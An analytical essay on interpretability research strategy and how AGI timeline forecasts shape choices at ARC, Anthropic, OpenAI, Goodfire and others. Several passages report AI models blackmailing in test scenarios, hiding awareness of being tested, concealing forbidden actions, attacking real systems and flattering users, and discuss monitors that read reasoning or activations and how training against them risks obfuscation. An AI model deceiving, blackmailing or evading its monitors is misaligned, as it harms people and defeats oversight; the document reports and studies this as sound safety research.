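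Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how this could be used to align powerful AI, though Winer doesn't speak for ARC as a whole. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it. They would give that structure and a description of the inputs the model will face to an algorithm that estimates the probability of catastrophe. Then they would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Training against this estimate risks obfuscation, just as training against a probe does, and Winer accepts that the estimator has to withstand it.

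ARC tries to achieve this by forbidding the estimator to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, whether in the whole model or in its parts. For example, if two neurons are active together on 100 samples, the estimator can't assume that they usually are. Winer also wants to divide the model into simple pieces that can't "conspire", because deception could arise from interactions between individually harmless neurons.

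The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models, includes a 10-parameter network for which this kind of reasoning works. The network takes two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and has to pick the smaller. It's wrong about once in 13,000 tries, so measuring its error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of tries.

Researchers calculated the rate from the weights. The network's answer depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that differ between regions of the input plane. A perfect network would switch its answer exactly on the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. In the two regions that contain this line, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal only to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the network switches slightly to one side of it. The sliver between the correct line and the actual one fills about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of a circle around the origin, or about 1 in 13,000,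 which is very close to the measured rate.

The example shows why ARC wants estimates based on structure. But in January 2026, the largest model in the collection that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and language models have billions. ARC is hopeful because of a conjecture, given in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

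Even then, the plan would also need a mathematically well-defined measure of good behavior. Winer lists this as a separate ingredient, and a complete account of a network wouldn't provide it.

### Whether full understanding is possible

The commenter who doubted that Gao's goal is coherent also considered an easier version, in which a person answers one question about a model at a time and can take as long as necessary. To be certain of an answer, the person would still need to understand the model in full detail, because hidden structure anywhere in it could make the answer wrong.

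The commenter used to be more optimistic about the lesser goal of getting answers that are more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but networks have properties that make this hard in practice too. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. Some attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, make the answer that the rest of the model favors less likely.

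A mathematician in the same discussion also asked whether each small region of the data might have a correct explanation while the model as a whole has none. If so, showing that a model is safe on all inputs would require explanations that together cover every relevant region.

ARC avoids the limits of human memory by not requiring that people understand the explanation. *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that are written in a formal language and could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. The post contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for.

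ARC also has a definition of full understanding, and Gao admits he has none. Under ARC's definition, researchers add up two kinds of surprise, measured in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, such as finding that two weights happen to be nearly equal. The second is the surprise that remains about the model's accuracy once they have the explanation. Their understanding is full if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the model.

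Checking the signs and sizes of the weights in the 10-parameter network took 14 bits. Comparing coefficients added 4, and the near-equality of *a*₀ and *a*₁ added about 22. The Alignment Research Center thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that produced the network. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests giving the task to an AI assistant. Developers would train the assistant to predict another model's behavior from that model's activations. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers people's questions using only that list. With enough data and computing power, the assistant should understand the model completely, even if no person does. But the assistant is itself a neural network, and people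 would have to judge it largely by whether its answers are correct, which brings back some of the uncertainty about behavior that Gao wanted to escape.

These proposals show that a complete account of a network could be useful even if no one can hold it in mind. They are less helpful if the goal is for people to understand AI themselves. The commenter liked most ambitious research programs, thought many were more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems, and suspected that they and Gao disagreed little about what to do. But they disliked pursuing a goal that was probably impossible because achieving it would be so valuable.

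### If dangerous systems arrive first

Suppose researchers are on course to explain a leading model fully in 2036, and a dangerous system appears in 2030. Whether their work helps in 2030 depends on what they have produced by then. A full account of a GPT-1-sized model would do little to make the new system safer, but a method that explained a small part of an existing model could be useful. Gao thinks his group's approach might be able to provide such a partial explanation. ARC expects that partial success in estimating rare failures could also have practical benefits.

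Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* treats timing as the main uncertainty. Its author is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools, and believes they can do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire's business is interpretability, so its optimism is weak evidence that the tools will be ready in time.

Ambitious work could also matter after 2030. Other dangerous systems will probably follow the first, and monitors that work on the first may fail on more capable successors. Gao says that people who use pragmatic methods hope those methods will keep working long enough. If timelines are short, ambitious researchers have to share that hope, because their work can protect people from later systems only if other tools have contained the earlier ones.

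## Anthropic's plan to understand models in time, and how it changed

Short timelines were one reason Google DeepMind's team stopped aiming at complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagines a reader asking whether the team is just giving up, answers "Maybe?", and concedes that in a strictly technical sense it is. Earlier in 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had drawn a different conclusion from similar timelines. His April essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, argued that if powerful AI may arrive before anyone understands it, researchers should work faster and governments should help them gain time.

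### Two dates and the gap between them

Anthropic had favored interpretability for years because making AI safe might prove difficult, rather than because of a deadline. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that AI might begin to rival the industrial revolution in impact within a decade, but it planned its research mainly around how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. If that turned out to be easy, existing training methods would largely be enough. If it was impossible, Anthropic would try to prove it and warn others. In the "medium-hard" cases in between, mechanistic interpretability seemed to be the company's best bet.

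Amodei's essay added dates. He thought AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The phrase suggests many genius-level systems working at once, which is more than AGI requires. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, as a true "MRI for AI".

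Amodei first describes this MRI as an instrument that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, which is the ambitious goal. Later in the essay, he describes it as a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. A checkup is less demanding, since a doctor can find a tumor without knowing everything about how the organ works. Developers would scan a model, use further training to address the problems they found, and scan it again. In a footnote, Amodei warns that the scans stop being independent evidence if developers train a model directly on the readings or consult them too often while adjusting its training.

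Amodei was optimistic because the field was moving fast, even though researchers had covered very little of any large model. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make this at most about 3% of the total. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected a model to have millions.

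The two forecasts leave a gap of between two and nine years. The table below gives rough estimates of how much faster research would have to go to close it, assuming the remaining work would take Amodei's five or ten years at the 2025 pace. Each estimate is that time divided by the time available from the end of April 2025, with or without a two-year delay to powerful AI.

| Powerful AI arrives without a delay | Delay | Speed needed if five years of work remain | Speed needed if ten years of work remain |
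|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | None | 3.0 times the 2025 pace | 6.0 times |
| End of 2026 | Two years | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| End of 2027 | None | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
| End of 2027 | Two years | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

In the most favorable case, researchers would need to work only about 10% faster. In the least favorable case, they would need to work six times as fast, and hiring six times as many people probably wouldn't be enough, since newcomers need training and some experiments have to wait for others. The calculation uses 2026 and 2027, the earliest dates Amodei considered plausible, and later dates would require a smaller speedup. He also thought an unfinished MRI would be worth having, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems and so raises the chance that the arrival of powerful AI goes well.

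### Faster research, and more time for it

Amodei first proposed putting more people on the problem. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability. He argued that they had a commercial reason to do so, because Anthropic would try to use it to win customers in industries that value explanations for decisions. He also appealed to academics, since many questions in the field don't need huge computing resources, and to neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. By the end of the year, Google DeepMind's team was instead asking researchers to move toward pragmatic work.

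Amodei also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would gain time only indirectly, by letting companies learn from one another and showing the public which ones were behaving responsibly. He opposed requiring the interpretability tests by law because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should require.

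Amodei saw export controls on advanced chips as a way to gain time. If the controls held China back, the United States and other democracies could approach the country of geniuses with a lead of one or two years, use part of that lead to advance interpretability, and still finish first. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to get there together, and he thought their rivalry would then rule out any slowdown. The two-year delay in the table is therefore generous, since it would use up all of the largest lead he hoped for.

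Amodei admits in a footnote that this plan has a weakness. Even if the United States leads China, companies decide when to build and release models, and an American company that waits may lose customers to another American company. Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies in democratic countries would slow down to address risk, given how much money AI can make. He thought a slowdown would be barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

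This makes the argument partly circular. Researchers need time to understand models, but they may get it only after they understand models well enough to demonstrate a danger. They can escape this circularity because demonstrating a danger, such as a single case of scheming, requires much less than an MRI. If Amodei is right about what would persuade people, pragmatic research may be one of the better ways to gain time for ambitious research.

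The reader of the DeepMind post who proposed policy and activism wanted to lengthen timelines more directly. If about 200 people work on interpretability, as Nanda estimated in 2025, then delaying dangerous AI by one day gives the field 200 extra days of work. A researcher who spent a year on politics would make up for the lost research by causing a delay of less than two days on average, and the delay would help every other kind of safety research too. But nobody knows whether one more campaigner would cause that much delay, or any, and a badly judged campaign could discredit the cause. The calculation also assumes that a researcher is as good at politics as at research.

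Amodei's essay starts from the opposite view of politics, that people can steer AI progress but can't stop it. Some people who have worked at Anthropic share his doubts about companies restraining themselves. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would harm them too much. Benton left to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

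Anthropic has since tried a limited slowdown of its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause in a new essay. Such a pause gives researchers longer to examine a finished model before the public can use it. It doesn't by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, and competitors can carry on as before. It therefore helps people who are checking a particular model more than people who need another five years to learn how networks work.

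Anthropic has also become more open to government action on the pace of AI development. In October 2026 it added a goal to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety targets. By January 15, 2027, it will either publish policy options for dealing with that pace or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic says it is worried that automated AI research could advance faster than safety measures and governance in general, but it doesn't mention interpretability here. Considering such policies goes well beyond the light-touch rules that Amodei recommended in 2025.

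### What became of the 2027 goal

Amodei also set a target for Anthropic that fell well before the period covered by his bet. The company aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which could mean the start or end of that year. The target and the bet are compatible if finding most problems in the models of 2027 is easier than diagnosing very advanced AI. Amodei may also have meant the target as something for his staff to strive for and the bet as a forecast.

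The target is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Auditors who find nine problems can't tell whether they have found most of them, since the model could have ten or a hundred. Researchers can get around this by planting problems in a model and counting how many the auditors find. But planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, so a high score would be encouraging but not conclusive.

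The Frontier Safety Roadmap doesn't include the 2027 target. Its nearest equivalent was a more modest goal, which Anthropic set in February 2026 and has since moved to its *Previous goals* archive. The goal was to use interpretability in alignment assessments by October 1, 2026, in a way that gave meaningful information beyond what behavioral tests provide. These assessments compare how a model tends to behave with the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. A method could meet the goal's standard by catching a single problem that the tests had missed.

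Anthropic was highly confident in the other parts of the assessment goal but only moderately confident in the interpretability part. One difficulty was that applying these techniques to a new frontier model might take until after its first release. This is the same race that Amodei described, but with a gap of perhaps weeks instead of years. The pause in general release could help close that gap.

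On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. All its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include interpretability evidence. The company had also tested its arguments for its models' alignment on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. The roadmap's remaining dated goals concern security, misuse, monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, and policy, and none sets a date for interpretability.

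Anthropic retired the goal after meeting much of it, and that doesn't amount to failure. But now that there is no public deadline, outsiders have to judge from the research whether Anthropic is on track to understand models in time.

Some of that research is promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information. The training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

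Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without the model's training data. This was an advance on the earlier hidden-goal exercise, in which some investigators had relied on such data.

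A description of this kind covers what an activation represents, but not the computation that produced it. If Anthropic reached the 2027 target with such tools, it would have the checkup Amodei described without an instrument that fully reveals how a model works. The target never strictly required full understanding, which helps explain how the company could keep Amodei's aim while its researchers changed what they worked on.

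Amodei's forecast of AI progress has stayed close to schedule. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. This is the judgment of a company that sells AI, but it matches the dates Amodei gave in 2025. The five-year end of his predicted range for the MRI is still more than three years away.

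### Problems in the models Anthropic already has

In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey describes how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the past year. The team used to concentrate on splitting models into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behavior. It now gives more weight to work expected to be useful within 18 months, and to new ways of studying how models think at different levels of abstraction. DeepMind's preferred window starts later, at two years. On its page about the team, Anthropic describes the same change more briefly, as a move from mapping the internal mechanisms of models to applying interpretability methods to real models.

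The reasons come mostly from Anthropic's daily work. It increasingly needs interpretability to explain misaligned behavior, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models. After the incidents in which AI models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, Anthropic had to find the causes and explain them to the public. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. For example, a developer might need to know whether a model that broke into a computer believed the computer was part of a simulation. The model's own account may be unreliable, so it makes sense to examine its activations.

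Lindsey also expects monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less useful, so the team wants to improve monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic is also concerned that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts, and Anthropic wants to know why before it trains the next model.

These reasons don't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2050, Anthropic would still be running models that sometimes attack real systems, and would still need to find out why. If AGI were instead going to arrive in 2028, but today's models never misbehaved and always wrote down their reasoning, most of Lindsey's case would no longer apply, while the DeepMind team's argument for preparing for an early AGI would be as strong as before.

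Rapid progress supports both arguments, so they are easy to confuse. It brings AGI closer, and it also leads to the release of capable but imperfectly aligned models. The worry about written reasoning does concern the future, but only the next few models. Anthropic's expectation that AI could automate research by early 2027 may well have influenced the team too. But someone who thinks that date is far too early could accept the new priorities without changing their mind about AGI.

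The change also didn't end the team's basic science. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still described the ambitious hope of reading a neural network like a computer program. The paper studied an obstacle that would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. A network passes information between its features through a channel with too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so two unrelated features can have a strong connection that does nothing useful or even makes the model worse. Someone reading the network like a program would mistake these accidental connections for instructions.

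Anthropic had already seen signs of the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections linked features that were never active together across millions of tokens. But researchers had no trained language model in which they could identify particular accidental connections and measure their effects until Turner and colleagues built one with a single layer. The long-term program still has fundamental problems to solve in models that small, which helps explain why a team with urgent work on full-sized models would give the program a smaller share of its time.

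Exploration without a fixed target has also produced some of the team's practical results. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. Several steering vectors stopped it from mentioning tests without making it blackmail more often, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand what was happening. A horizon of 6 to 18 months leaves plenty of time for this kind of exploration, but much less for a ten-year attempt to explain a whole model.

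Amodei argued that the approach of powerful AI makes it more urgent to understand models. At Anthropic, more capable AI also created immediate problems that only people with interpretability skills could help solve, and these competed with long-term work for the same researchers. Amodei's plan counted on the field growing quickly, but he didn't discuss how much of that growth would go to work on current models.

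Amodei could still win his bet on the MRI as late as 2035, despite this change. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about what Anthropic needs now, and a team can put off a promising project because something else is more urgent. But the bet now depends more on people outside the company, or on AI doing more of the research. Amodei thought academics were well placed to help because much of the basic science needs little computing power. A university group can train and study a one-layer model, but it usually can't examine the activations of a Claude model that Anthropic hasn't released.

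## How other laboratories and funders cite timelines

Google DeepMind's team and Amodei both cite dates in their arguments about interpretability, but other organizations mostly do not. OpenAI and an Oxford researcher each argue for a kind of interpretability research without giving a date for AGI, and two critics reject the ambitious program for reasons that don't depend on when AGI arrives. Goodfire mentions that AGI may be near, but mainly to explain why the work is urgent.

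One way to tell whether a predicted date for AGI matters to an argument is to imagine changing it. If people would choose different research, the date supports their choice. This is partly true of the Google DeepMind team, which could take on slower targets if AGI came later. If people would change just the pace of their research or the amount of money they ask for, the date only adds urgency.

### OpenAI's ambitious bet

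Leo Gao and five colleagues presented a new way to train readable models in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), eighteen days before the Google DeepMind team announced its change of approach. They begin by comparing how soon two kinds of interpretability become useful. They call reading a model's chain of thought "immediately useful" because what current models write seems informative about behavior such as deception. They say mechanistic interpretability has been less immediately useful so far, and the path from small details to complex behavior is much longer.

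OpenAI still wants the slower work, because relying entirely on the chain of thought is brittle and may stop working over time. A complete account of a model's computations would require fewer assumptions. This argument is about how long a tool stays useful and doesn't include a forecast of AGI. If, for example, written reasoning became uninformative in 2027 and readable models weren't ready until 2035, OpenAI would have to depend for eight years on its other safety work, such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

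In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and researchers try to untangle the result after training. Gao and colleagues instead trained networks that were less tangled from the start. They used a design close to GPT-2's but forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks, they cut the network down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

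One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this uses two neurons in the first layer, one that detects a quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later step finds the opening mark, ignoring the text in between, and copies its type to the end. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections. For harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, they found only partial explanations, though these still helped predict the model's behavior.

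Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights were easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, which is the most encouraging result for scaling the method. But sparse models are inefficient to train and run, and these were much smaller than leading commercial models. OpenAI's researchers suggest either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding more efficient ways to train readable ones. They call the project "a very ambitious bet" and don't set a date for either approach.

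OpenAI does set dates for other work. In late October 2025 it announced an internal goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it was still working toward that date in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That month OpenAI also reported that experiments per researcher were at their highest since it began tracking them in January 2025. Fortune (2026) noted that people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to be improving itself within a few years.

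An automated researcher may not be AGI, but OpenAI expects one in March 2028 and so has reason to ask what its interpretability research can deliver by then. Gao and colleagues published their work about 28 months before that date and didn't mention it. The date could count against their program, since it leaves little time for people to make sparse models practical, or in its favor, since it suggests that AI could soon do much of the work. OpenAI's researchers make neither argument, so the company's forecasts are poor evidence of why it pursues sparse circuits.

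### The arrangement with Goodfire

OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire in 2026 were about more immediate problems. That summer, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during this period. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who thinks most neurons are readable, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

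Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition, but the two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside groups to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The others are Transluce, METR and Apollo Research, which will check whether models could secretly work against their developers.

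Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. According to the OpenAI description he quotes, Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, with the main objective of "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

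OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is pragmatic interpretability, since it starts from problems in models that OpenAI is training now and succeeds if researchers can fix them. OpenAI would find Goodfire's help just as useful if AGI were thirty years away. OpenAI is pursuing both kinds of interpretability, with its own staff working on a long-term bet and Goodfire working on current training runs.

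### Goodfire's race

In a July 2025 essay on optimism, Goodfire's founder and chief executive, Eric Ho, agrees with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence, and adds that leaders in the field believe AGI could arrive within the next few years. Ho calls for "radically more investment, energy, and talent" to explain, debug and deliberately design the most intelligent models. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take similar timelines seriously but advise against more researchers pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

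They reach different conclusions because Ho is more optimistic about the research. Biologists have to work with imperfect measurements of living things, whereas researchers can inspect every weight in a network and repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow. Ho also thinks that models organize what they learn in ways people can recognize. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. The slowest work, such as labeling the parts of a model, may not need people, because Goodfire already uses AI agents in its research.

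Ho's other reason is that interpretability might progress rapidly if many more people worked on it. He estimates that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and he points out that computer vision and language processing went from academic curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years once people scaled them up. But researchers in both fields had scores that quickly showed whether a change had helped, while people still disagree about how to measure understanding equally well. Ho also chose fields that succeeded, so his examples don't show how often a small field grows quickly and still falls short.

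If AGI were thirty years away, most of Ho's case would be unchanged. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive behavior. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", and Ho thinks good debugging tools could have helped them find out why. Companies would want such tools whatever the forecast. The short timeline in Ho's essay adds urgency, but he chooses research based on whether it can succeed and what people could do with it.

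Ho's argument is weaker if the timeline is very short. If AGI were a year away, a field of 150 people probably couldn't train enough newcomers in time, and money for deep understanding might do more good elsewhere. Ho says that the timeline is uncertain and that success isn't guaranteed, but he doesn't say how soon AGI would have to arrive for him to recommend something else.

When Goodfire announced new funding in February 2026, it reported that it had used interpretability to guide a language model's training and had cut the model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by half. The company is hard to classify as ambitious or pragmatic because it wants a fundamental science of neural networks but can sell parts of that science long before the rest exists.

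### Transluce, Oxford and the value of feedback

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is another group working inside OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on November 13, 2026, gives a schedule only for the project itself. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. The announcement concerns evaluation more than interpretability, so it shouldn't be taken as Transluce's view of how to divide interpretability research.

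The terms affect how soon outsiders can learn about the most advanced systems. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

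Transluce has also helped develop AI assistants that interpret other models. One of these, the Predictive Concept Decoder, uses the encoder and decoder design from *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Its developers trained it on about 100 million tokens of web text to predict what a model will do from 16 active concepts. Fazl Barez of Oxford discusses this method in a January 2026 agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. He thinks an explanation must help someone find and correct an error, and that accurate predictions are the wrong goal.

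Barez imagines a doctor who asks a medical AI why it recommended surgery. A second model, trained to read activations, answers that the patient's heart condition and age mattered most but hair color also contributed. The doctor replies that hair color shouldn't matter. An AI agent locates the relevant parts of the medical model, compares several ways of changing them and permanently edits the weights. It then tests whether hair color still affects the recommendation and whether the edit has damaged anything else.

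Barez argues for this approach mainly because results provide feedback. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it seems reasonable, but Barez concludes that an explanation was right if an edit based on it fixes the problem. This argument is close to the Google DeepMind team's case for objective tests, and Barez makes it without giving a date for AGI or a deadline for the research. Barez hopes for fast progress, but the argument would also apply if progress were slow.

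The argument needs some qualification. Neural networks are redundant, so an edit in one place can fix a problem that mostly arises elsewhere, and Barez accepts that other pathways may survive a correction. The expert can also be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The AI suspects a lung infection, and the supposedly more rational diagnosis is jet lag. A careful doctor would worry about a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal and is more likely after a long flight. A system that permanently learned from this correction would become more dangerous, even though the edit had worked as the expert asked.

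Barez does care about when abilities appear during training. Some appear suddenly, so developers who wait to see dangerous behavior may act too late. He proposes tracking the internal parts that such an ability would need, then estimating the chance that it will appear within a given number of training steps. This warning would be equally useful under short or long AI timelines.

### What a funder's terms can reveal

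The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds research on how to keep AI systems under control. In early 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it to support independent alignment research and help address the safety and security risks of AGI. This reason includes no prediction of when those risks will arise. The money is for alignment research in general, so it doesn't favor either ambitious or pragmatic interpretability.

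The terms of a grant can be more informative than the reasons given for it. A rule that research must be useful by a certain year would exclude slower projects. The length of a grant is weaker evidence, because a funder may offer one year as a trial and expect to renew it. Separate money for basic science could mean that the funder expects long timelines, or that it expects short ones but wants a hedge in case it is wrong.

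A two-year grant that starts in January 2027 would end nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A funder who treats that date as the deadline for safety research should care mostly about what the project can deliver in its first 15 months, while one who thinks the important systems will come later can wait for the final results. The same grant could therefore suit funders with very different timelines.

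The table compares the statements by what they say about time and how much it matters to the choice of research.

| Statement | Date | Time mentioned | Work favored | Role of time in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on sparse circuits | November 2025 | A "long path" to full understanding, with no AGI date | Ambitious interpretability, as a complement to other safety work | Chain of thought helps now but may not last |
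| OpenAI on Goodfire's assessment | November 2026 | Current training runs | Monitoring, debugging and alignment | The need is immediate |
| Goodfire's essay on optimism | July 2025 | AGI possibly within the next few years | Deep understanding and the tools it makes possible | Adds urgency |
| Transluce on its pilot | November 2026 | Six weeks, with a follow-up in early 2027 | Checking OpenAI's alignment tests | Sets the project's schedule |
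| Barez's agenda | January 2026 | No AGI date or deadline | Explanations that lead to tested corrections | None, since the case rests on feedback |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | Early 2026 | Refers to the risks of AGI | Independent alignment research in general | Identifies the danger |

### An objection that needs no date

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the ambitious program is a mistake on any timeline. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists make forecasts by studying larger patterns rather than following every molecule in the atmosphere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability researchers to do the same.

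They also object that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can only work with something much shorter. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A summary would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are. This is a good argument against explanations that people can hold in mind, but it doesn't rule out ARC's plan to have an algorithm use explanations that no person could read.

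Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that seemed to matter most to a model's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that the highlights barely changed when they replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In 2021 another group found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. In 2023 researchers studying Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, spent months finding a group of parts involved in a single task. Those parts did worse when they slightly changed the task's format.

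In their May 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns from more than a decade of interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning as if it will fail. They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behavior. They say this method has already helped make models more honest and harder to attack.

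Hendrycks and Hiscott don't use an AGI forecast in either part of their case, but a forecast would affect the two parts differently. If models are too complex for anyone to explain, another twenty years won't help. A poor record is a stronger reason to expect little by 2029 than by 2050, because a young field can find better methods. Short timelines would therefore strengthen the argument from the record.

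Interpretability's record has also improved since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, for instance with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the steering vector in that work acts on a pattern across many neurons, the level they recommend. A researcher could follow their advice and build the same tools as Google DeepMind's team without any opinion about when AGI will arrive.

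## What a timeline forecast implies for the choice

The argument that does rely on dates, that researchers should be pragmatic because timelines are short, is incomplete. A forecast gives the chance that little time is left, but the choice also depends on whether a project would be ready in time and how much it would be worth if it were. These other factors can reverse the conclusion, and a small calculation shows when they do.

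### A model with two cases

Suppose AGI arrives either early, with probability *p*, or late, with probability 1 − *p*. "Early" could mean before the end of 2030, the Google DeepMind team's cutoff for short timelines. Any other date works too, as long as the other numbers are consistent with it.

Each kind of work has some chance of being ready and still useful when AGI arrives. For ambitious work, call this chance *a*₁ if AGI is early and *a*₂ if it is late. For pragmatic work, call it *b*₁ and *b*₂. A pragmatic success counts as one unit of value, and an ambitious success is worth *V* units. The expected values are then:

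Ambitious work: *V* × [*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₂]

Pragmatic work: *p* × *b*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *b*₂

The forecast matters most when pragmatic work is better in the early case and ambitious work is better in the late one. Setting the two expected values equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p*₀ = (*V a*₂ − *b*₂) / [(*V a*₂ − *b*₂) + (*b*₁ − *V a*₁)]

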